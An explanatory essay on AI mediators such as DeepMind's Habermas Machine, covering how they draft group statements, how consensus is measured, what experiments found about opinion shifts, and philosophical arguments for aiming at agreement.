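# Should AI Mediators Aim to Reduce Disagreement Among the People They Serve?

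## What AI mediators do and what "less disagreement" can mean

An AI mediator is an AI system meant to help people in a disagreement communicate, agree or decide. Most current ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have tested them on policy questions, hiring decisions, charity budgets and a dispute over a basketball jersey, and some people now use chatbots in their own arguments at home. Many studies use the amount of agreement at the end as a main measure of success. But "agreement" can mean several things, and a mediator can produce one without the others.

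Suppose five people have to discuss whether the voting age should be 16. Joan is firmly against it, another person is against it but less sure, one is undecided, one is mildly in favour and one is strongly in favour. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans et al., 2026) uses the same question to explain how an AI mediator could help such a group. Each person sends the AI a short paragraph giving their view and reasons. The AI drafts several versions of a group statement meant to express what they can all accept. The five vote on the drafts, comment on the winner and vote again on revised versions. They might end up with a statement that Joan could endorse while still opposing the change: schools should teach more about politics whatever happens to the voting age, and if Parliament does lower it, it should start with local elections.

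### The tools

The system in this example writes group statements. The best-studied system of this kind is the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 people in the UK. The Habermas Machine uses caucus mediation, in which the mediator deals with each person privately and the participants do not speak to each other.

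When an AI facilitates a live chat, Joan and Iris do talk to each other, and the AI joins in. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, 2026) built a facilitator that can summarize the discussion, nudge someone who has gone quiet, or play devil's advocate when the group seems to be settling too fast. Each time somebody posts, a language model scores each of these moves from 0 to 100 for how much it would help. If the best score is above 70, the model writes a message making that move. The system sends it unless someone has posted in the meantime, in which case it starts over with the newer conversation. One version shows the message to the whole group, and another gives each member a private helper.

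A reflection chatbot talks with each person before the group meets. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested one that spends seven minutes with each person. It asks what they think, which parts they know and which they assume, and how someone on the other side might reason. It is instructed to stay neutral and keep its replies to two or three sentences. Malik would already have tried to state Iris's case before the meeting.

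Polis and Remesh are platforms that sort opinions, and they suit groups of thousands better than groups of five. Users post short statements and vote on each other's. Machine learning then groups people who vote alike and identifies where the groups agree and disagree. Users don't have to endorse a shared statement. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts Polis, which shows the shape of the disagreement, with the Habermas Machine, which condenses opinions into a single statement. But votes on separate statements convey little of people's reasoning, as Tessler and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper.

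AI assistants are also used in private disputes. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), participants play a buyer and a seller disputing a basketball jersey that the buyer ordered for a sick nephew. Each first divides 100 points among the issues to show what matters most to them. The mediator, either a language model or a novice human, can see both lists and decides when to step in and what to say. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a tool that prepares people for mediation of a roommate conflict and writes a summary for the session. Everyday use is less structured. A Ukrainian news item, InternetUA's *ШІ замінює друзів і психологів у вирішенні сімейних конфліктів* (2026), mentions a couple who turn to ChatGPT during quarrels to talk more calmly. It also warns that a chatbot with too little information may give categorical advice that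 makes the conflict worse, an obvious danger when only one of the two describes the quarrel to it.

### Deliberation, with and without a joint result

The tools for public questions mostly exist to support deliberation, in which people give and weigh reasons before reaching a decision or a considered opinion. One of two well-known formats for deliberation is the citizens' assembly, which brings together a randomly chosen group that resembles the population. The group hears from experts, debates the matter and makes recommendations. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, put the typical size at 50 to 200 people.

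In a deliberative poll, the organizers survey a random sample of citizens, brief them, have them discuss in small groups and survey them again. In-person polls rarely have more than a few hundred participants, but online polls can be much larger. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analyse a 2022 poll with 6,342 people in 32 countries, where an automated moderator managed the queue of speakers and limited each turn to 45 seconds.

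An assembly has to produce recommendations that all or most of its members can support. A deliberative poll only requires participants to complete a second questionnaire, so it can succeed even if their views end up further apart than they were at the start.

### Four things that can fall

A report that a mediator reduced disagreement may mean that people's positions moved closer together. This is convergence, and it fits the strictest sense of "disagreement", which is a difference in the positions people hold on a question, however they feel about each other. Positions can also move without converging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide real donation money among charities. Their AI facilitators did not bring the members' budgets significantly closer together, but they did shift the share that some charities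 received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having a facilitator.

Hostility, as distinct from disagreement, is dislike or distrust of people on the other side. Researchers call it affective polarization when it occurs between political camps. Joan can enjoy Iris's company while thinking her completely wrong about the voting age, or share most of her views and be unable to stand her. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which an AI assistant suggested messages to one of the two people in a divisive political conversation, who could use, change or ignore them. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express and advocate their views. Neither side's policy positions changed. Willingness to let opponents speak is much closer to low hostility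 than to convergence, though it is not quite the same as liking them.

The results for the reflection chatbot are more mixed. Before the group discussion, its users reported slightly more empathy for the other side than people who had reflected alone in writing (a standardized difference of 0.15). After the discussion, Li and colleagues found similar levels across all their groups on most survey questions. Positions converged in every condition. On a 7-point scale, the distance between the two most extreme members of a group shrank during discussion by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after written reflection and 0.37 after an unrelated video. Each decrease is statistically distinguishable from zero, but that doesn't show that the decreases differ from one another. From start to finish, the average person moved about three quarters of a point whichever preparation they had.

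Less disagreement can also mean that a group becomes willing to accept a joint text or decision. Endorsement, meaning how strongly a person says they agree with a given text, can rise without anyone changing their own position. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that people may endorse a group statement because they regard it as the outcome of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement", rather than because it matches their view. Politics depends heavily on this kind of acceptance, as when voters who lose a referendum accept the result without changing their minds.

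Joint decisions are also where live facilitators have had their clearest success. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, groups of three had to pick the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate. With an AI facilitator, the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high, and the share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%, although the facilitator did not know which candidate was right.

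This seems at odds with *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), which reports that in recent studies people liked live facilitators, but the facilitators rarely improved consensus. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. People disagreed about the job candidates because they were missing information, so the disagreement could disappear once they shared what they knew. Joan and Iris could share every fact they have and still differ about what a country owes its 16-year-olds. "Consensus" also means an identical vote for Córdova and colleagues, but a small distance between budgets for Parisi and colleagues.

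Finally, people may hold mistaken beliefs about how far apart they are. According to Enríquez and colleagues, partisans systematically overestimate how extreme their opponents are, and correcting the error increases support for democratic norms. Joan may believe that Iris would give the vote to 12-year-olds. A mediator could correct her just by showing her what Iris wrote, without changing either woman's view on the voting age. Presumably people can also underestimate their disagreement. For example, five people who have just signed a vaguely worded statement may think they agree more than they do.

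### Measuring it

Psychologists worried about how to measure consensus long before language models. Conway and Schaller (1998), in *Methods for the Measurement of Consensual Beliefs Within Groups*, call it "tricky" and review several methods, including percentage agreement, dispersion and correlation, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. Research on AI mediation uses closely related methods.

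Endorsement is the simplest to measure. Researchers show people a text and ask how much they personally agree with it, typically on a 7-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They usually measure hostility with the feeling thermometer, on which people rate from 0 to 100 how warmly they feel towards a group. A common measure of affective polarization is the rating someone gives their own party minus the rating they give the other party. To detect mistaken beliefs, researchers can ask Joan to guess where Iris stands and compare the guess with Iris's own answer.

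The remaining measures all concern positions:

- The *group agreement index* is the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, taken as a positive number. If 80% agree and 20% disagree, it is 60. An even split gives 0 and unanimity gives 100.
- *Variance* measures how widely positions spread around their average. One squares each person's distance from the average, adds up the squares and divides by the number of people minus one.
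- The *partisan gap* is the distance between the average position of one camp and that of the other.
- *Kendall's rank correlation* compares who stood above whom before and after a discussion. One takes every possible pair of people, subtracts the number of pairs that swapped order from the number that kept it, and divides by the total number of pairs. A result of 1 means that nobody changed places, and −1 means that the order reversed completely. Goyal and colleagues use it to measure what they call opinion mixing: the lower the correlation, the more mixing.

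The five people's views can be scored from 0 (strongly against votes at 16) to 10 (strongly in favour), with 5 as neutral. They start at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The average is 5, the squared distances from it add up to 40, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 10. For the partisan gap, Joan and Malik vote for one party, Pete and Iris vote for the other, and Sue supports neither. Here are two ways the discussion could go.

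| | Joan | Malik | Sue | Pete | Iris | Variance | Rank correlation with start | Group agreement index | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | – | 0 | 6 |
| Case A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Case B | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

In case A, everyone has moved halfway towards the middle and their order is unchanged. In case B, Joan has dropped her opposition, Sue is now in favour, Pete has changed sides, Iris has softened her position and Malik has not moved. Of the ten pairs, six keep their order and four swap (Joan with Malik, Joan with Pete, Sue with Pete, Sue with Iris), so the rank correlation is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

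Variance falls by three quarters in both cases, so it does not distinguish between them. The group agreement index does not change, because two people are for, two against and one neutral in every row. The index counts the people on each side and ignores the distance between them, so it can also mislead by rising when they are no closer together. If everybody's starting score rises by one point, the five scores are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, as far apart as before. But Sue is now in favour, the split is three to two, and the index has risen from 0 to 20.

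The partisan gap does distinguish the two cases, since it halves in A and nearly closes in B. But measuring it requires knowing who belongs to which camp, and it leaves Sue out. Because it averages each camp, it can also hide how individual members moved, and it doesn't show that Malik didn't move.

Only the rank correlation measures the reshuffling directly, and it doesn't measure whether the group has come closer together. Goyal and colleagues read a pattern like case A as consistent with conformity, or with the statistical drift of extreme answers towards the average, and one like case B as a sign that people reconsidered. That is a reasonable first guess, but people give somewhat different answers whenever they fill in a questionnaire twice. In the two of Goyal and colleagues' online polls that had a control group, the median rank correlations among people who took no part in any discussion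 were only about 0.30 and 0.39. A low correlation therefore means little without a control group to compare it with. It also doesn't show what caused the reshuffling, since a mediator could produce case B by misleading Joan and Pete as easily as by giving them good arguments.

The numbers in the table don't measure hostility, endorsement, or what the five believe about each other. The five could end case A hating each other, or keep their original positions and all endorse the statement about schools and local elections.

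There are four main views of what a mediator should aim for. The first is agreement, because groups have to act together. The second is protecting disagreement, because it has a value that a push for consensus can destroy. The third is understanding between the participants, whether or not they agree. The fourth is whatever aim the participants choose. Defenders of these views differ on how good deliberation affects disagreement, when a mediator's influence becomes manipulation, whether mediators shared by many groups make opinions more alike, and who gains when conflict falls.

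## How the Habermas Machine writes a shared statement and what its experiments found

The Habermas Machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Its developers at Google DeepMind gave it the narrower task of writing a text, based on several people's opinions, that those people will say they agree with. They did not train it to change anyone's own position on the question, but in the experiments people's positions did move, mostly towards the rest of their group.

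### From private opinions to a final vote

In a real session, as in the voting-age example, participants write private opinions, vote on drafts, comment on the winning draft and vote on revised drafts. A group usually has five members, who discuss three questions in about an hour. Before and after the session, they rate how far they agree with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high". They have five minutes to write each opinion, a paragraph that averages 65 words.

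The system returns four drafts at a time. People rate how strongly they agree with each draft and how good its argument is, then rank the drafts to vote for a winner. They privately write critiques of the winning draft, and the system uses these critiques, the draft and people's opinions to write revised versions. Finally, everyone chooses between the best original draft and the best revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question, and people know throughout that an algorithm writes the statements.

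The Habermas Machine writes and selects statements using two language models, both versions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2022. The larger one, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), writes the statements. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on group statements that earlier participants had rated as high in quality. The smaller one, with 1.4 billion parameters, is the *personalized reward model*. It takes in the question, one person's opinion and one draft, and outputs a score predicting how much that person will agree with the draft.

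The researchers trained the reward model on the rankings of earlier participants. They split each ranking into pairs and adjusted the model until the draft that a person preferred tended to get the higher score. They used a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers draft A to draft B is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so it depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups.

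For each draft that the group sees, the larger model writes 16 candidates and the reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The software runs an election using these predicted rankings and shows the group only the winner. The group's four drafts are therefore chosen from 64 candidates, most of which no human reads.

### A simulated election by hand

Three of the people discussing the voting age are enough to show how the election works. Joan is firmly against votes at 16, Sue is undecided and Iris is strongly in favour. Suppose the model has written three candidates:

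- A: Keep the voting age at 18 and teach more politics in schools.
- B: Teach more politics in schools whatever happens to the voting age, and if Parliament lowers it, start with local elections.
- C: Lower the voting age to 16 for local elections now.

The reward model predicts how much each person would agree. The scores here run from 0 to 10 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | A | B | C | Predicted ranking |
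|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 8 | 6 | 1 | A, B, C |
| Sue | 5 | 7 | 4 | B, A, C |
| Iris | 2 | 6 | 9 | C, B, A |

Each candidate is somebody's first choice, so counting first choices would give a three-way tie. The Habermas Machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. Sue and Iris rank B above A, and Joan and Sue rank B above C, so B wins both comparisons two to one and is the overall winner.

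Majority preferences can also run in a circle. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its narrowest victory. A wins because it has the stronger chain against both B and C. Its chain to C through B has a strength of 6, compared with 5 for C's direct victory over A. Its direct victory over B has a strength of 7, compared with 5 for B's chain to A through C.

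The method is also clone-proof, meaning that near-copies of a statement don't split its vote. This is useful because a language model can easily write the same thing twice. If Sue and Iris both wanted B and the model had worded it in two slightly different ways, each version might get one first-choice vote, the same as Joan's favourite, even though two of the three people want B. Under the Schulze method, each version beats Joan's favourite by two to one.

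The simulated election counts only the order of each person's scores. Adding up the scores in the table would also make B the winner, with 19 points against 15 for A and 14 for C. But suppose Joan writes her opinion more fiercely and the model predicts scores of 10, 2 and 0 for her. A would then lead B on total points, 17 to 15, but B would still win the election because nobody's ranking has changed.

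### The forerunner: please the average or the least satisfied?

An earlier DeepMind system did combine the scores themselves. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a formula with an adjustable concern for inequality, α. If u₁ to uₙ are the members' predicted levels of agreement, the value of a statement to the group is

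W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)).

When α is 0, W is the average score. As α grows, low scores count for more, and W approaches the score of the least satisfied member. (At α = 1, where the formula is undefined, W is the nth root of the product of the scores.) Suppose five people would score one draft 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, and would all give another draft a 5. The first draft has the higher average, 6 against 5, but the second would win if only the lowest score counted, 5 against 2.

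When Bakker and colleagues tried different settings on real groups, they found no reliable difference in either the average agreement or the lowest, even though choosing between serving the group as a whole and protecting whoever likes the result least seems morally important. In one comparison, the statements chosen for their average got higher agreement from the least satisfied member. One likely reason the settings made so little difference is that the candidate statements resembled each other. If a model writes 16 compromises from the same five opinions, different rules will often pick much the same text.

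Choosing among candidate statements helped. On questions that divided the group, at least one statement won everyone's support in 40.8% of rounds when the system chose from 16 candidates, compared with 31.9% when it used a single candidate.

The researchers also secretly left out some members' opinions. Those members agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less on the 7-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. So the statements reflected the views of the particular people in the group, rather than generalities anyone would accept. Someone whose opinion the model misreads will therefore probably get a statement that represents them less well.

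In one published example, three participants gave their views on lowering speed limits. Two thought the limits were mostly fine, though one of them wanted some lower limits in built-up areas and better enforcement. The third wanted lower limits to reduce pollution, save fuel and prevent deaths. According to the statement the system wrote, the present limits were appropriate, but enforcement should be stricter near places such as schools, and people should be taught how driving too fast affects fuel use and pollution. The statement included the third participant's reasons but left out the demand for lower limits.

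The Habermas Machine switched from averaging scores to using rankings. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call it questionable to directly compare the strength of different people's preferences, and note that doing so may reward people who exaggerate.

### The contest with human mediators

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. The mediators were trained to write good group statements and earned a bonus each time the group preferred theirs, with bonuses totaling up to about half their base pay. In each round, the other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

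That is a clear but modest lead over briefed amateurs, who had to do the part of the job that best suits a language model, turning five paragraphs into one. This experiment had no critique round, so the mediators could not find out what people disliked and try again. They also could not ask Joan what she was really worried about, as a professional mediator would in a private meeting. We can infer little from this result about how the system would do against professionals.

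The machine's statements were longer than the human-written ones, averaging 126 words against 105, and people tend to favour longer texts. When the researchers adjusted for length, participants still agreed more with the machine's statements. A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel's ratings showed no statistical difference between machine and human statements in how fairly they summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

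The critique round improved the machine's statements. In the three main cohorts, which had 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68% of the time. To test whether people preferred the revision just because they had worked on it, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 new participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system used them for only some of the new drafts. People ranked the drafts that used the critiques higher than those that didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

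### People's own positions moved

The group agreement index rose over the session in all three main cohorts, by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 percentage points. If one person in a group of five moves from a minority of two to the majority, the index rises 40 points, from 20 to 60. A rise of eight points is therefore equivalent to one such move in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

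People noticed some of this themselves. In 30.1% of rounds they reported that their view had moved closer to the group's, in 4.6% that it had moved in some other way, and in 60.3% that it hadn't changed. Yet in two thirds of rounds they chose the group's final statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of what they now thought, though some may have chosen it because they found it better written.

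The reward model was trained only to predict which texts a person would rank higher, and the system wasn't rewarded for changing people's views. But because people ranked the texts after reading them, a draft that persuaded its readers a little would presumably have ranked higher than one that left their views unchanged. Training for endorsement could therefore have favoured persuasive drafts without anyone intending it. The experiments don't settle whether this happened. According to the 2026 paper, participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view, which is reassuring about open pressure, though people can't report influence they didn't notice.

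Tessler and colleagues tested whether people moved toward agreement simply because they learned what the others thought. They had 372 people rate each other's opinions without any group statements. These people's agreement index barely changed (−0.5 points, well within chance), and the difference from the groups that used the machine was statistically significant, so reading other people's opinions was evidently not enough.

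But these participants didn't write critiques either. The extra thinking and writing may change minds, rather than the shared statement. An exploratory analysis of the contest with human mediators, which also had no critiques, offers a little evidence against this. It found similar convergence in the rounds that the human won. That suggests that a good group statement can move people without a critique round, and that it doesn't matter much whether a machine or a person writes it. However, those rounds were not a random selection, since in each one an amateur had written something that people liked.

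The participants who agreed most with the final statement also moved most towards the others' starting positions. The researchers take this as a sign that finding a good statement allowed people to shift. Another possible explanation is that people who were already moving towards the others' views found the statement easier to endorse.

All these changes were measured in a survey at the end of an hour-long session. The researchers report no later follow-up, so we don't know how long Sue's new position lasted. The study also measured little besides positions, endorsement and the quality of texts. An article in Communications of the ACM criticizes it for leaving out the social side of deliberation, such as mutual respect, which its author thinks requires people to engage with each other directly. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández examines the idea of democracy behind a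 tool designed to generate agreement.

### Who moves towards whom

About 77% of the discussions in the main cohorts started with people on both sides. Depending on the cohort, the majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%.

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the statements favoured the majority. They used a sentence encoder, a program that turns each text into 768 numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. Treating these numbers as coordinates, they drew a line for each question from a plain "no" to a plain "yes" and measured where every opinion and group statement fell on it. They found that 96% of the group statements fell between the group's most opposed opinions. They then calculated how much weight the minority's opinions would need, in a mixture of everybody's opinions, to match the statement's position.

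Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers. In the statements revised after people's criticism, the weight rose to 0.36. On a line with the majority's opinions at +1 and the minority's at −1, the first statement would sit at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28, closer to the minority but still on the majority's side.

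The critiques moved the statement towards the minority's view, but people's own positions moved towards the majority's. A statement can represent a minority generously and still be followed by more movement from the minority than from anyone else. Judging whether a mediator treats minorities fairly therefore requires looking at both the statement and how people's positions change.

The measure is also rough, since where an opinion falls on the line accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the positions people reported before the discussion. It shows which side a text leans to, but not whether the text includes the minority's best argument. The speed-limit statement might score quite well because it mentions fuel and pollution, even though the person who raised them didn't get lower limits.

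The researchers also checked whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority. They found no significant relationship and concluded that the content of the statements, not mere exposure to the majority's view, caused the shift. That conclusion is too strong, because their estimate of 0.058, with a standard error of 0.07, is compatible with no effect, a small negative effect, or a positive effect more than three times as large as the estimate.

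### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from a crowdsourcing website. To test the system on a more representative group, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits people for citizens' assemblies. The foundation assembled 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Agreement within groups rose as it had in the earlier experiments.

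Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could also see whether different groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine.

| Position | Support before | Support after | Evidence for a shift in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong (P < 0.001) |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Strong (P < 0.001) |
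| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal (P < 0.05) |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Marginal (P < 0.05) |

Views on Brexit did not change at all. Opposition to universal free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the shift in ratings was not statistically significant. The analysis was exploratory, and with nine questions there is a fair chance that at least one would pass the 5% test by luck. The results on prisons and asylum are strong enough to remain significant after a strict correction for this, but the other three may not be.

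On asylum, the discussions turned a minority view into a narrow majority view. In a real assembly, that shift could change the recommendation, so it matters why people moved. They may have heard good arguments for the first time, but the machine may also have picked up a slant in training. Tessler and colleagues tested for this by checking whether groups moved further towards "agree" when their statements leaned that way relative to the middle of the group's own opinions. Again they found no significant link, but the estimate was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.26, so a modest effect is quite possible. The test also relies on differences between groups, so it could not detect an effect if the system's wording nudged every group equally.

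Unlike real assemblies, this one did not hear from experts. Its members had only what they already knew and what the others wrote, and the system doesn't check facts. If all five people in a group believe that crime is rising when it is falling, the machine may well write a clear and popular statement that crime is rising. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge this and recommend using the system only as part of a larger process with a carefully balanced set of participants.

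### Since 2024

Chinchilla was already an old model when the results appeared. Tessler and colleagues found that their small reward model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer Google model that they had prompted but not fine-tuned. They suggested that fine-tuning a larger model would improve the results further. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so the comparison may well come out differently now.

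No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments with human groups. The virtual assembly was a replication by the same researchers. Others have reused their data. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), for example, draws on the assembly's discussions. Reusing data can reveal new things about the old sessions, but it can't show whether the effects would appear in other countries or with other models.

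Other researchers have studied parts of the method. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) examines whether 16 candidates per election and four drafts per group are enough to find common ground when the number of possible statements is practically unlimited. It proposes a standard called the proportional veto core, under which a minority can block statements in proportion to its size. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) rebuilt the selection step with Gemma 2, a small open Google model, and varied the number of candidates from 1 to 50. More candidates brought no clear improvement, but language models did the scoring. Bakker and colleagues found that people preferred statements chosen from 16 candidates to single ones. Their finding should count for more because it rests on human judgments, though it came from a different model.

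*Habermolt*, a public platform whose developers include Michiel Bakker, extends the idea by giving each user an AI agent. The agent interviews the user, then writes opinions and ranks statements for them while they are away. The Schulze method picks the winning statement, as in the Habermas Machine. By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents and had held 140 deliberations. Replacing the Schulze method with another way of counting the same rankings made little difference, much as Bakker and colleagues had found with their rules.

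The developers also report a trade-off between statements that everyone recognizes as their own and statements that a policymaker could act on. Two AI judges rated statements from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The platform's statements scored 2.2 and 1.5, while statements from a single prompt that asked for specifics scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges also assessed how often each kind of statement represented an agent's user better than a simple baseline did, and their results differed widely. According to one judge, the specific statements did so 26% of the time and the platform's statements 62%. The other judge's figures were 87% and 93%, which suggest almost no trade-off. No human users took part in the test.

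On *Habermolt*, users can correct what their agents write, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the platform's own agents ever revised one. In the Habermas Machine's experiments, people ranked the drafts themselves and wrote critiques of the first winning draft. The system then used the critiques to revise it.

Related methods are also being used with much larger groups. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* describes a project in which over 2,500 Americans gave their views in their own words, responded to each other's ideas and voted on propositions generated from everyone's writing. The software guide *sensemaking tools* includes a "Simulated Jury", similar to the Habermas Machine's simulated election, that ranks generated propositions to identify consensus.

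### Making it fair, and making it bigger

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues divide the fairness of such a system into three parts. *Fair generation* means the candidate statements reflect the group's range of opinions. *Fair ranking* means the reward model predicts everyone's preferences equally well. *Fair aggregation* means the voting rule treats people properly. They describe the voting rule as a transparent lever that designers could adjust to give minorities more influence.

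The evidence so far suggests that the choice of voting rule may not matter much. Bakker and colleagues changed the rule and saw no reliable effect on people's agreement. A rule can only choose among the candidate statements it is given, so if none of the 16 includes the lower speed limit that one member wants, no rule can select it. Variety among the candidates probably matters more than the voting rule, but the 2024 system did nothing to ensure it beyond avoiding exact duplicates.

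Fair ranking could fail less visibly, because the group doesn't see the simulated election. Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the system's predictions about them and letting them correct mistakes. Joan could then see that the model predicted she would like statement C, and correct that prediction.

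For larger groups, they propose *hierarchical aggregation*. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, merge those statements in ten groups of ten, and then merge the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would be much easier than checking a single text drawn from a thousand opinions. They also worry that optimizing for endorsement in very large groups would produce short, bland statements.

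Small distortions could build up from level to level. Suppose 200 of the thousand hold a minority view and are spread two to a table. They are outnumbered at every table, so their view survives the first level only as far as each table's statement preserves it. If every level kept 80% of the minority's weight, about half would be left after three levels (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If every level instead gave the minority more than its share, as the revised statements did in the experiments, the minority would end up with far too much influence. These figures are illustrative, and the proposal still needs testing with real groups.

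The final statements in the experiments also had no real consequences, such as changes to taxes or voting rights, so participants had little reason to misrepresent their opinions. The system relies on people giving their real opinions, and the authors say it needs testing with people who don't. In a real decision, Joan might pretend to want the voting age raised to 21, hoping for a compromise at 18. Counting only rankings keeps people from gaining an advantage by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but it doesn't stop them from lying about what they want.

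## The case for aiming at agreement

The most practical reason for a mediator to aim at agreement is that people sometimes have to act together. Joan and Iris live in the same country, and polling staff there can't hand a 16-year-old a ballot because Iris approves and take it back because Joan doesn't. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can get some of the things they want only by following a common rule or plan.
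2. When they disagree about the plan, they can't follow it together until enough of them accept one.
3. So a mediator that helps them accept a plan helps them get something they want.

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes the "circumstances of politics," in which people need a common course of action even though they disagree about what it should be.

Voting can't always replace agreement. A vote settles a matter only if the losers go along with it, and many groups have no way to make them. A couple can't settle a quarrel by majority, and neither can two armies negotiating a ceasefire. Voters also have to choose from the options on the ballot, while a mediator can help people think of a better one, such as first letting 16-year-olds vote in local elections as a trial.

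According to this argument, the group needs to endorse a plan it can act on, but no one has to change their mind. A mediator that brought members' positions closer together without getting them to accept any plan would not have met that need.

### Agreement through reasons

People can accept a plan because somebody threatened them, or because it was late and they wanted to go home. Jürgen Habermas's theory explains why agreement based on reasons is worth more.

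In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Jürgen Habermas distinguishes two ways of getting other people to cooperate. In strategic action, one person influences another through threats, rewards or deception. In communicative action, the speaker tries to reach an understanding that the listener is free to reject. Suppose Iris tells Joan that 16-year-olds should vote because some of them pay income tax. She implies that her facts are true, that her proposal is right and that she means what she says. Joan can challenge any of these claims, and Iris is committed to defending them with reasons. If Joan comes to agree, it is because of what Habermas calls the unforced force of the better argument.

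In a 1983 essay on discourse ethics, he takes over a set of rules for such discussions from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Anyone able to speak may take part, question any claim, make any claim, and express their wishes and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) extends the idea to law and politics. A norm is valid, on this view, only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. The case for mediation adds one more step:

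1. A decision that binds people is legitimate if they could all accept it for good reasons.
2. When people do agree after a free exchange of reasons, that is strong evidence that they could.
3. So a mediator that helps people agree in this way helps make their decisions legitimate.

The step from "could agree" to "do agree" is the weakest. People may agree out of politeness even when everyone was free to object, and an hour of failing to agree doesn't prove that another week would have failed too. Habermas doesn't expect real debates to end in consensus. He treats a majority vote as a provisional result, which the minority accepts while keeping the chance to win the majority over later. He also distinguishes a consensus, in which the same reasons convince everyone, from a compromise, which each side can accept for reasons of its own. (Critics dispute whether a machine whose users never speak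 to each other should carry his name at all.)

The argument also sets conditions that a mediator may fail to meet. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, lists several from this tradition: people need the relevant information, a roughly equal chance to speak, and the ability to trace the outcome back to the discussion. If an AI condenses thousands of contributions into a page that nobody can check, people have little reason to regard the result as theirs, however many say they like it.

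### Disagreement that rests on a mistake

The mistaken beliefs that partisans hold about each other give mediators an aim that is harder to object to:

1. People often believe they are further apart than they are.
2. Because of this belief, they avoid talking to each other and reject compromises they would otherwise accept.
3. So a mediator that shows them where others really stand corrects an error and removes an obstacle, without pressing anyone to change their view.

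Enríquez and colleagues cite two pieces of evidence. In research by Braley and others, people who saw accurate charts of others' views reached more consensus across party lines and became more willing to take collective action. In a 2024 "megastudy", which tested many interventions side by side, correcting mistaken beliefs about opponents was among the most effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices.

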